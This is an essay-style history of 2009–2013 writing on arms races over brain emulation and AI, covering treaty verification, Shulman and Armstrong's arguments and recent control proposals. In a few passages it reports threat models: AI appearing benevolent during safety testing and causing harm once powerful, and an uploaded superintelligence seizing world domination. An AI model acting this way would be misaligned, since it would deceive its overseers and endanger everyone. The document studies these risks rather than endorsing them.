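# Early proposals for avoiding arms races over brain emulation, 2009–2013

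## What brain emulation is, and why states might race for it

Whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, means copying a particular human brain into software closely enough that the software behaves as that person would. "Emulation" also refers to the resulting software person. If people could copy minds, would rival states race to do it first? Would such a race be more or less dangerous than a race for artificial intelligence that engineers design from scratch?

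A few researchers took up these questions between 2009 and 2013. The technology did not exist then, and it still does not. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation most likely a few decades away. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

### The people who asked

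Most of the early authors had ties to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence or the Future of Humanity Institute. The Singularity Institute was a small Californian non-profit, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked on how to give a very powerful AI goals that people could accept. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had once shared a blog with Yudkowsky, wrote in a post called *Shulman On Superorgs* that the institute's creed was that "the world will soon be ruled by a single powerful mind". The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group in Oxford University's philosophy faculty, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

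The two groups overlapped heavily. Carl Shulman, whom the Singularity Institute supported, wrote or co-wrote most of the papers on arms races, some of them with Bostrom and with Stuart Armstrong, who also worked in Oxford. In January 2010 Shulman gave a seminar there, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Hanson was a research associate of the Oxford institute. Agreement between two of these authors is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had no connection to each other.

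### What it would take to copy a brain

The technical account of brain emulation came from a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussions into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, which named three capabilities an emulation project would need: scanning, interpretation and simulation.

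Scanning means imaging an entire brain finely enough to show which cell connects to which. The workshop's consensus was that this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The most likely method was to preserve the brain chemically, slice it and image the slices with an electron microscope, which would destroy the original brain.

Interpretation is where the project needs an understanding of neurons. Software has to trace each cell through the images, find its synapses (the junctions between cells) and work out from the look of a synapse how it behaves. That takes good mathematical models of every kind of part. It takes surprisingly little insight into how the parts add up to a mind. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already compared the task to porting a program to a new machine, which an engineer can do without understanding the program, provided he understands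 the language its author used. ("Upload" is the older word for an emulation.)

Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain vary widely because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating one human brain in real time would take 10^18 calculations per second if it is enough to model neurons as units that fire spikes at one another, and 10^22 if the model must also track the currents and ion channels in each cell's membrane. They called such estimates "quite debatable". For comparison, the fastest supercomputer of June 2008 managed about 10^15 calculations per second and cost around $100 million.

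The risk of a race depends partly on which of these capabilities matures last. If it is computing power, emulations of progressively larger animals will appear first, giving everyone warning of a human one. If it is knowledge, such as how to infer a neuron's behaviour from an image of it, sufficient computing power will already be available when someone makes the discovery, and a fairly small project could move quickly from emulating simple brains to emulating human ones. Sandberg and Bostrom added that emulation is more subject to political and economic control when money can relieve the constraint, such as a shortage of processors or microscopes.

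Their own guess was that money would be the constraint. They estimated that a "Manhattan project" that spent a billion dollars on hardware instead of a million would have sufficient computing power 11 to 19 years sooner, depending on which price trend one extrapolates. The workshop had set social questions aside, so the roadmap does not discuss what governments might do with this estimate. But it implies that a state willing to spend that much could buy a head start of more than a decade over a university laboratory, though not over another state that spent as much.

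### Emulation and other kinds of AI

De novo AI, such as today's language models, is artificial intelligence that people design or train from scratch, without copying a particular brain. Neuromorphic AI lies between de novo AI and brain emulation. Its builders borrow principles from the brain, such as a learning rule, but don't copy any particular person's brain.

These distinctions matter mainly because the systems may have different motives. An emulation starts with the memories and attachments of a known person, whom others can interview beforehand. A de novo or neuromorphic AI might not have anything like human motives.

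Unfortunately the routes are not separate. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that if researchers learned to simulate the brain's small circuits efficiently, they might use them as a general learning system, which would be AI and nobody's copy. So a state that set out to race for emulation might find neuromorphic AI on the way. Nor would success end the matter. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, presenting joint work with Shulman in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, called emulation "not a stable resting point", while holding that it might help people to build safe AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

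### What a state would gain

The economic argument comes from Hanson and predates the writing on arms races. His 1994 essay assumes that designing intelligence is very hard. If so, computers will match the power of a brain well before anyone can write a mind to run on them, and human labour will still be the most valuable thing in the economy when emulations arrive. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, because if human-level de novo AI were already in use, much of the economic reason for emulating people would vanish.

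Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, and she may agree even if the copy has to borrow money to buy its own hardware. Other lawyers may refuse, but a few who accept are enough for copying to continue until the wage for contract law falls close to the lowest that any one of them will work for. By then, a large share of contract lawyers may be copies of one woman. The number of uploads grows as fast as factories can build computers for them. Wages fall and total wealth rises, and Hanson thought almost everyone could be better off with sensible taxes or widespread share ownership.

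Three properties of emulated minds stand out for a government. It can copy them, so after training one good engineer it can have as many as its machines can run. It can run them faster than a biological brain. It can also save a mind at a chosen moment and restore it later, so a mind destroyed in service loses only the time since its last backup.

Copying and speed draw on the same budget, as a little arithmetic shows. For a fixed stock of computers,

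number of copies × speed = total computing power ÷ computing power for one emulation at human speed.

If a government's computers can perform 10^24 calculations per second and each emulation needs 10^18, the government can run a million emulations at ordinary speed or a thousand at a thousand times ordinary speed. Over six months, either arrangement yields half a million person-years of work. But each of the thousand fast workers lives through 500 years of subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it), long enough for one discovery to build on another many times over. If each emulation needs 10^22 calculations per second, however, the same computers can run only a hundred at ordinary speed.

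The formula leaves out some limits. Signals take about a millisecond to cross a brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the computers running one real-time emulation must be within that distance of each other. For an emulation running a thousand times faster, the limit would shrink to 300 metres. Hanson noted that ordinary computers, like everything else in the outside world, would seem slow to a fast upload. A chemist who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for chemical reactions to run at their usual speed.

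In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagined saving the state of an emulated worker at its peak on a good morning, starting a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and deleting the copy afterwards. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of less than an hour. It requires workers who do not mind deletion. The superorganisms of his title are groups of related emulations who accept deletion for the group's aims.

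### From wealth to a race

In 1994 Hanson thought brain emulation had "no clear military implications", apart from the general danger of sudden change. He treated upload soldiers as just another case of labour getting cheaper, which did not show whether attack would become easier than defence or how fast a country could arm. He did see that a ban in one country would fail, since without a world government or strong agreements some other country would go ahead. He concluded that governments should not delay the transition, because a later one would be more abrupt.

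Shulman drew the opposite military conclusion, using Hanson's later work on growth. If emulations could double an economy every few weeks, a country that allowed the most productive kinds could soon gain economic and military superiority over one that did not. Shulman made this argument about emulation specifically, rather than borrowing it from the discussion of AI.

The advantage of being first depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose the first developer has a lead time of six calendar months over the next. If its economy doubles every three weeks, it will double between eight and nine times before the rival begins, reaching about 400 times its original size. If it doubles every ten years, it will grow by less than 4 per cent in the same period. Hanson's calm of 1994 is reasonable at the slower rate but hard to defend at the faster one. Nobody has shown which rate emulation would bring,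 and Shulman's scenario requires factories, mines and power stations all to keep up with the faster one.

Like economic growth, an intelligence explosion could make a short lead decisive. This is a rapid rise in machine ability once machines do the research that improves machines. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, expressly counted emulations of human brains among the software minds that commentators expected to set one off. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) then argued, about AI in general, that a rival only months behind might be many generations behind in technology, far enough for the leader to disarm it even if it had nuclear weapons. Applying this argument to emulation is an inference, though a fairly short one, since the argument depends on fast research and emulations would be fast researchers.

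In the sense these authors use, a race is a contest in which each side gains by finishing first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of this for AI and said that it could apply to similar technologies. They did not say which precautions an emulation project might skip, but earlier writing suggests some. The 2008 roadmap has researchers emulate large mammals before humans, partly to investigate safety, and a government in a hurry might skip that stage. It might also put to work emulations that are not quite good enough, most of which Hanson expected to go mad or attempt suicide.

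Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw two AI races under way, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. There is no such race over brain emulation, and the case for expecting one still rests on incentives.

On these authors' view, the winner might take everything. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or an uploaded person who had been enhanced to superintelligence and achieved world domination. Bostrom listed avoiding dangerous arms races among the benefits of a singleton, and listed among its dangers that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. States might therefore race to form a singleton,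 even though a singleton could also stop such races.

States that want neither the race nor a single ruler could sign a treaty, but rivals need a way to verify that both are keeping it. *New START Verification* (Thielmann, 2010) described the inspection rules of that year's American-Russian nuclear treaty as a way to give confidence that both sides were complying with the limits on deployed weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but an emulation would be data (some 8,000 terabytes at the level of spiking neurons, by the 2008 roadmap's estimate), and nobody outside a data centre could tell it from anything else stored there. Hanson suspected that even a world government might fail to stop people from uploading and copying in secret, perhaps using cryptography to hide the work.

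## 2009–2013: Whether arms control could work for machine intelligence

Carl Shulman discussed treaties in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, a July 2009 paper for the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Barcelona. Several writers had already called for regulation to slow the development of thinking machines, so that people would have time to make them safe. Others, who expected an intelligence explosion, replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, and some pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman asked where the comparison with nuclear weapons does not hold. He returned to the subject with Stuart Armstrong in 2011, in an extended abstract for the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*.

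In 2009 Shulman wrote of "sapient software programs". The phrase refers back to the opening of his abstract, where he counts emulations among such programs, and the abstract does not separate them from de novo AI when it turns to arms control. In 2011 the subject was narrower. Shulman and Armstrong wrote about AI programs that design their successors, and did not discuss emulation at all. (A reader's comment underneath came closer. It asked whether companies might race as well as states, and mentioned IBM and Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue.)

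Shulman and Armstrong thought AI differed from nuclear weapons in how much a short lead is worth, how dangerous development is, and how easily a state can cheat.

### What a short lead is worth

Shulman and Armstrong thought AI could upset the balance of power by speeding up research. A government could spend heavily to gain sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years, then use it to accelerate all its other research. They did not expect AI to upset the balance by improving one weapon after another. Drones had become important by 2011, but a state slightly behind in drones can still deter its enemies with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

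They argued that one government might have the technology to itself for at least a few months, and cited as evidence the dates when the first five nuclear powers first tested a bomb: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The gaps between them ranged from three to eight years. Some would presumably have been longer without help, since Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and Britain had formally taken part in it.

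A gap of four years mattered less in the 1940s than it might with AI, because neither side's research had speeded up. Roughly,

lead in years of ordinary research = lead in calendar years × speed-up of research.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949. If AI had made American research ten times faster, the United States could have done forty years' worth of research in that time. A lead of only six months would allow just as much if research ran eighty times faster. Shulman and Armstrong thought that with a large speed-up, the leader could keep its monopoly with far less money and far fewer deaths than it would have taken the United States to keep its nuclear one.

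Five dates for one weapon are weak evidence about a different technology, and theft may matter more with software. Soviet spies stole atomic bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium. A spy who copies an AI program needs only computers to run it, so a leader that cannot keep its software secret may have no lead to multiply.

Superior technology probably would not let a state disarm a nuclear power, either. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that even artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, would struggle to do it. States can protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack by keeping them physically disconnected from outside networks. Swarms of tiny drones might block some missile launchers, but probably not all, and dozens of warheads could survive. The Modern War Institute's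 *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says that superintelligence might produce a weapon that overwhelms every enemy system, but that the comparison with Hiroshima may exaggerate how quickly the effects of superintelligence would arrive.

A few dozen surviving warheads would deter most governments, so a first strike would have to be nearly perfect, and nobody could rehearse it. Shulman and Armstrong's claim is therefore easier to defend in a weaker form. A short lead in AI could be much more valuable than the same lead in nuclear weapons without being decisive. That may be enough to start a race, because governments act on what they fear a rival could do.

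### Accidents during development

Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely unlikely, and a more formal analysis after the tests supported this conclusion. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that the episode reveals little about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a global catastrophe, since the scientists' reassuring answer meant that nobody had to make that choice.

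Shulman and Armstrong relied on an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that AI systems with a wide variety of goals would all find it useful to gather resources and defend themselves. Such a system could appear benevolent during safety testing, while it was weak, and do great harm once it was powerful. They thought that developers with plenty of time and a careful, centralised project could very probably avoid these dangers, because they could drop a risky approach and take a safer one.

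A race would take that time away. Everybody would share the risk of an accident, while the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner, so each government would have reason to accept more risk than is good for the world. For example, more computing power would let AI systems run much faster than people, or in much greater numbers, and either would speed up research. But people could no longer supervise the work in detail, so the systems would have to make more decisions for themselves, using methods general enough to cope with almost anything, which are harder to predict. The governments most optimistic or careless about the risks would tend to move ahead. In 2013 the two published, with Nick Bostrom, the game-theoretic model of this problem promised in the 2011 abstract.

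### Catching and punishing a cheat

As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains, each state that has agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons must declare how much nuclear material it has and where. International inspectors then visit the declared sites regularly, take measurements, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance. This system works because a bomb needs rare materials and large, specialised equipment.

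Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware, both of which are widely available. They wrote that verifying a treaty would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout each country.

Punishment might also come too late. If a state breaks a nuclear agreement, others can still impose effective sanctions after they find out. But a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough, by the time its rivals found out, to withstand anything they could do. Detection would therefore have to be early as well as reliable.

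### A treaty worth more and harder to get

Shulman and Armstrong thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because an AI capable of an intelligence explosion would threaten every state as soon as somebody built it, through an accident or domination by whoever controlled it. One more nuclear state is not an overwhelming threat to the others, since nuclear deterrence has been fairly stable and existing nuclear powers protect their allies.

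Shulman and Armstrong also expected agreement to be harder, because AI is useful at every stage of its development and its early benefits far outweigh its early harms. Governments would have to give up medical and economic gains now to avoid a distant danger that nobody could describe precisely. They thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risk. They were more hopeful about an agreement that let development continue under stricter safety measures and shared the benefits among all the powers.

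A small calculation, which is not theirs, shows how the difficulties combine. Suppose a state gains W by cheating if nobody finds out in time, and loses P if somebody does. Let d be the chance of timely detection. Cheating pays on average when (1 − d) × W is greater than d × P, so inspections deter a cheat only if

d > W ÷ (W + P).

If the prize for cheating equals the penalty for being caught, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching a cheat to deter cheating. If the prize is nine times the penalty, they need a better than 90 per cent chance. An intelligence explosion raises the prize and, once it has happened, may reduce the penalty to nothing. It also lowers the chance of detection, because researchers and ordinary computers are hard to watch.

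The risk of accidents helps the treaty, but it restrains only governments that believe a rushed project might kill their own citizens. Those governments will put a lower value on W.

Early AI systems might help with enforcement. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2013) surveyed existing proposals for dealing with dangerous AI. In the journal version, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) credited Shulman with the idea that AI less advanced than the kind subject to controls could search the results of mass surveillance and wiretapping for signs of a secret project. In his 2010 paper on emulation, Shulman had also suggested using machine intelligences as treaty inspectors.

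Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 version was more drastic. If early AI gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, they could enforce safety rules on everybody and "go slow" on later steps. This could make later development safer, but somebody would have to win the first stage before enforcement began. It would do little to prevent a race to win that stage, and might even make winning more attractive.

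### How far the comparison applies to emulation

Since the 2011 abstract leaves emulation out, applying its argument there is an inference, and some parts fit better than others.

The argument about short leads applies fairly well to emulations, since they would be fast researchers, but the leader might extend its lead less quickly than with de novo AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify, whereas conventionally programmed AI has to be easy to modify for engineers to manage it as a software project. An emulation project could add more workers and run them faster, but it might not be able to make each generation much smarter than the last.

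The argument about accidents applies less well to emulations. Omohundro's reasoning concerns machines whose goals could be almost anything, whereas the first emulation could be a copy of a known person, so switching it on would put human survival at less risk. Some danger remains, because people who behave well while they have little power can behave badly once they gain it, and nobody could closely supervise emulations running a thousand times faster than their overseers. Altering an emulation to make it more useful could also make its motives less familiar. Research on emulation could also produce neuromorphic AI before it produces an emulation, and Omohundro's argument would then apply in full.

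Detection would probably become harder as a project advanced. The scanning stage requires many microscopes and a lot of money, so inspectors might notice it. But a particular brain has to be scanned only once. After that the emulation is a file, and a state that has copied or stolen the file needs only computers. An agreement on emulation would therefore be easiest to verify before the first successful scan, when governments would have the least evidence that they needed it.

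If this is right, a race for emulation would be less dangerous than a race for de novo AI in one respect, because an accident during development would be less likely to kill everybody. That would also weaken the case for a treaty. A government with little fear of its own project would see emulation mainly as a prize, and would have to rely on inspectors to stop its rivals from developing it.

### The case that regulation must fail

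In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that no such treaty could work. The essay is about AI in general and the military use of robots. McGinnis was arguing against Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had proposed that humanity give up the technologies that could lead to human-level AI.

McGinnis thought that if the United States alone gave up AI, rogue states would only have more incentive to develop it. A global agreement would have to overcome the obstacles that had prevented nuclear disarmament, and Iran and North Korea showed how hard that was. It would also be harder to verify than nuclear disarmament. There are relatively few ways to build a nuclear bomb, and they need substantial infrastructure, but many routes might lead to human-level AI, and people could research it "in a garage". He doubted that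 a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

Joy had suggested that scientists take something like a Hippocratic oath against dangerous AI research. McGinnis replied that many would refuse because they did not share Joy's fears, that many governments would not let their scientists keep such an oath, and that private industry would pay others to ignore it. Even a conscientious scientist might break it by accident, because nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will advance AI.

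Instead, he proposed public money for "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not decide on its own to harm people. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that would advance AI with suitable safeguards, much as the US National Institutes of Health choose medical research. The programme would start small. If friendly AI then kept a head start in computing power, it could help guard against other kinds of AI.

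This is a plan for winning a race safely, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If AI research can be done in a garage, a modest grant programme cannot ensure that friendly AI is built first. He also assumed that a machine's indifference to human welfare would be fairly easy to fix through programming. Sotala and Yampolskiy disagreed, citing work suggesting that human values are too complex to write down precisely.

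McGinnis's main reason for calm was that people fear AI because they imagine it with human motives. Evolution made animals put themselves first, he argued, but AI need not share that history or the desire to escape constraints and take power. He did not discuss emulation, but an emulation would share that history completely because it would be a copy of an evolved mind. His reasoning therefore implies that emulation is more worrying than de novo AI. Shulman and Armstrong's reasoning about accidents implies the opposite, because they feared goals that people would not recognise. So whether human motives are a danger or a safeguard matters a good deal when comparing the two races.

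Others shared McGinnis's expectation that states would not hold back. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent the creation of AI. They generally agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create AI first. On LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, a reader posted a reference to Shulman's Barcelona paper in the comments on *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*. Another participant thought a race was bound to happen and the useful question was "which teams to back, and which teams to hinder".

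The historical evidence is stronger than these opinions. Tomasik cited the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no arms agreement had ever stopped the United States from pursuing a new technology it wanted and could develop. Greenwood found only one area where agreements might have held back a Soviet programme, a limit on the number of warheads that existing missiles could carry. He later judged the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, but it restricted one use of a known technology and did not stop the technology from advancing.

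Tomasik's counterexamples were bans on whole classes of weapon, including biological and chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Nuclear arms control has also had more success than McGinnis described. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* records that treaties commit all but ten states to not acquiring nuclear weapons. States can break these commitments, but few have tested a bomb. Greenwood's pattern suggests that AI arms control would fail if governments saw AI only as an advantage, but that a treaty might be possible if they came to see it as a danger to themselves. Shulman and Armstrong were counting on governments coming to see it that way.

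### The survey of 2013

Sotala, who was at MIRI, and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, went through the same dispute proposal by proposal. Their survey was about AGI. They discussed emulation mostly in a separate part, as a possible way for people to keep up with AI rather than as something for treaties to restrain.

Proposals for regulation took several forms. Universities could set up boards to review AI research, as they already do for medical experiments, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. The American judge Richard Posner had suggested a federal board that could forbid research if it posed an undue risk to human survival. The most detailed proposal, by Grant Wilson, was an international treaty. A body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research, and if there was, states would have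 to regulate or temporarily prohibit it. The treaty would also set up ethical oversight of researchers and some supervision of scientific publications.

Any such scheme has to cover the whole world, since one state outside it might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Sotala and Yampolskiy collected many reasons to expect problems. Nobody had found a clear line between ordinary AI and AGI, so it would be hard to define what a treaty prohibited. Researchers who thought the rules were silly might follow the wording while ignoring the purpose. The physicist Mark Gubrud had argued that automation would make countries more self-reliant and therefore less inclined to cooperate. The economist James Miller feared that a nation losing the race might start a nuclear war to stop the winner, even if the war would kill most of its own population.

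Timing was another difficulty. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, and a colleague had suggested that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement so striking that the public and politicians could no longer ignore AGI. But human-level AI might follow too soon afterwards for governments to negotiate a new kind of arms control treaty, which takes years.

Sotala and Yampolskiy still generally favoured regulation, but did not know which kind would work best. They noted that states had successfully regulated many technologies by international agreement, and considered an AGI arms race "one of the worst possible scenarios".

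Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment, the complete abandonment of the technology. Its supporters had cited, for example, China's withdrawal from seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s. The two researchers replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. Western countries had given up the pesticide DDT, but they had reasonable alternatives to it, and AGI probably has none. Sotala and Yampolskiy knew of no general-purpose technology like AGI that humanity had given up for good.

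Two of the survey's less prominent remarks still hold up. One is that advanced research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. The other comes from the independent writer Gwern Branwen, who had argued that progress in computing depends on a small number of expensive chip factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that a team of emulated researchers might be copied and run much faster than everyone else. If the team was far enough ahead of any rival, it could work on safe AI without trading safety for speed. But it could also wield tremendous power, so its members would have to be extremely trustworthy. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that emulation research might lead to AGI before it led to emulations, though it would not necessarily bring AGI much sooner.

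### What inspectors can see in 2026

AI research still needs only people and computers, but the computers are now much easier to find. Companies train the most capable models on very large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are visible to satellites. Few factories can make the chips, and the United States controls their export. Shulman and Armstrong expected that inspectors would have to search a whole country for hardware, but inspectors looking for frontier AI could start with a list of large data centres. Someone working in a garage, as McGinnis imagined, might still have a useful idea but could not train a frontier model there.

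Several current proposals build on this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while leaving today's safe applications available. Verification is central to it because the parties do not trust each other. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes four possible responses by states to advanced AI and finds only one without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that one, humanity builds an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and probably uses it. In the preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the parties recognise that the treaty's stability depends on verifying compliance.

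Scher and his co-authors work at MIRI, and MIRI staff also wrote the book. The institute supported Shulman's work in 2009 and is still arguing for control, so the agreement among these documents does not show that support has spread. Abiri (2025) offers more independent support in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which attacks the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling oversight to win. He accepts that AI creates real national security problems, but thinks they call for stronger regulation.

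The sharpest criticism comes from an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think-tank, who argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. The analyst expects American companies to mostly obey the rules and Chinese companies not to, and adds that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them. The analyst cites Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as precedents.

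Suspicion of this kind is a reason to insist on good inspections, since states that trusted each other would not need them. The think-tank's other objection is harder to answer. The National Institute for Public Policy analysis calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon whose numbers inspectors can count and cap. A missile has one purpose, whereas the same chips can train a dangerous model, run a harmless one or forecast the weather. Counting chips would show a state's computing capacity but not how the state was using it. Inspectors would also struggle to detect a better algorithm that let a state do more with its permitted chips. To limit "dangerous AI research", as Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would have to watch researchers too, which is the intrusive monitoring that Shulman and Armstrong described in 2011.

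*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a trade-off between transparency and security in any agreement with inspections. Inspections that reveal compliance may also reveal weaknesses, and the harm to a state's security can outweigh the benefit of the deal. An inspector who can tell what a data centre is computing may also learn commercial and military secrets.

Disputes about access can decide what a treaty covers. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The inspections mattered because seismographs could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Later that year the two sides agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations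 from a distance, but not underground. An AI treaty might similarly limit only the largest training runs.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly concludes that a total ban on military uses is unworkable, but that states could ban some applications if the rules were clear and compliance verifiable. The prospects for new inspections of any kind are poor, however. Research from Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and that verified compliance has declined for thirty years.

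Arms control is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, which states owned, because private firms build most frontier AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, observe that these firms can change global security faster than governments can write rules. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, also stresses the limits of traditional arms control.

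Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a treaty, with each state ready to sabotage or attack a rival's project before it reached superintelligence. Like a treaty, this depends on seeing what the rival is doing. IAPS discusses the possibility that a sudden algorithmic breakthrough in the United States would catch China unawares, but would be surprised if that happened, given how steady progress has been. Threats don't require inspectors to enter a rival's buildings, but a mistake about the rival's progress could start a war.

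None of these arrangements deals with emulation, so how they would apply is again an inference. A high-end AI chip can perform about 10^15 simple calculations per second. At Sandberg and Bostrom's lower estimate of 10^18 for one brain, an emulation running at human speed would need about a thousand such chips, few enough to escape notice inside a large data centre. A thousand emulations would need a million chips. At their higher estimate of 10^22, a single emulation would need ten million. These figures are rough, since chips seldom reach their top speed and a brain model might be limited by memory instead. But they suggest that inspectors who counted chips could miss one emulation but would notice the computing power needed for a workforce large enough to change the balance of power.

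A limit on training would not restrict brain emulation, because an emulation gets its abilities from the scanned brain and needs no training run. A treaty that covered emulation would have to include the microscopes used to scan brains.

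## 2010: Emulations as rivals, soldiers and treaty inspectors

Most arms control proposals assume human inspectors, who are few, slow and able to carry secrets home. Shulman suggested in his 2010 paper on superorganisms that emulations might make better inspectors. He did so near the end of the paper, after arguing that emulations could make some states more willing to go to war. Both arguments concern emulation itself, unlike most of the early writing on treaties, and both start from the willingness of some emulations to accept deletion for the sake of a group.

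### Why an emulation might accept deletion

An employer could save an emulation at its peak and run a fresh, disposable copy for each short job. These copies would raise output because they would never be tired, bored, distracted or asleep. For a longer job, one copy could study the task first. Once it understood the task, the employer would save its state and start further copies from there, each doing one piece.

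That gain comes only once, and Shulman expected more from experiments that build on one another. A developer could train thousands or millions of copies of one person by different methods, test them all, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest to free their computers. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He thought most such changes would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Some improvements would work only on the mind used in the experiments, so emulations descended from one person could build up an advantage that outsiders could not copy.

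People might consent to this for different reasons. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, whether or not the survivor is strictly the same person. Shulman cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Shulman noted that the question was about a person's successor, while a deleted emulation would often leave only "siblings" copied from the same original. Someone with a broad enough view of survival might still regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a drunken night.

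Others might care more about a cause than about surviving. A soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her commitments. Such people wouldn't have to be common, because whoever runs the project chooses whom to scan. Even a person who cares only about her own future has a reason to encourage loyalty among her copies. If she expects to become two people and cares equally about both, she will want them to care equally about each other.

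### Loyalty from a saved state

A copy that had agreed in advance might still change its mind when it was about to be deleted, so Shulman proposed testing copies beforehand. Every copy started from the same saved state begins with the same motives and loyalties. A group could therefore start some copies, give them psychological tests, put them in staged situations and directly monitor their running software. The results would apply to all the other copies started from that state. An army cannot test its recruits this way, because a recruit who has been through one staged temptation may recognise the next.

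Copies would still change with experience, so members of the group would agree to run only for a limited time before fresh copies replaced them. The group could then have any number of workers with the same stable motives, and they could cooperate even where no court would enforce a contract.

Some jobs, however, require months of experience, and a negotiator whose memory was reset every week would not be much use. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Shulman wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel, deals with the same problem for AI in general. They suggest that freshly started systems could supervise the experienced ones and stop them from doing anything catastrophic. A majority vote among many systems with slightly different histories could also remove random changes in values, but not a flaw in the saved state, since every copy would have it.

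They also point out that people's goals are partly about themselves. Two copies of a person who wants to be happy do not share a goal, because each wants its own happiness, and they may come into conflict. A reader commenting on Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* made a similar point, that emulations who all believed the individual comes first would agree perfectly and still not form a superorganism. The 2010 argument therefore holds only if there are people whose loyalty to something outside themselves outweighs their self-interest, or if that loyalty can be produced afterwards.

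### How competition would favour such groups

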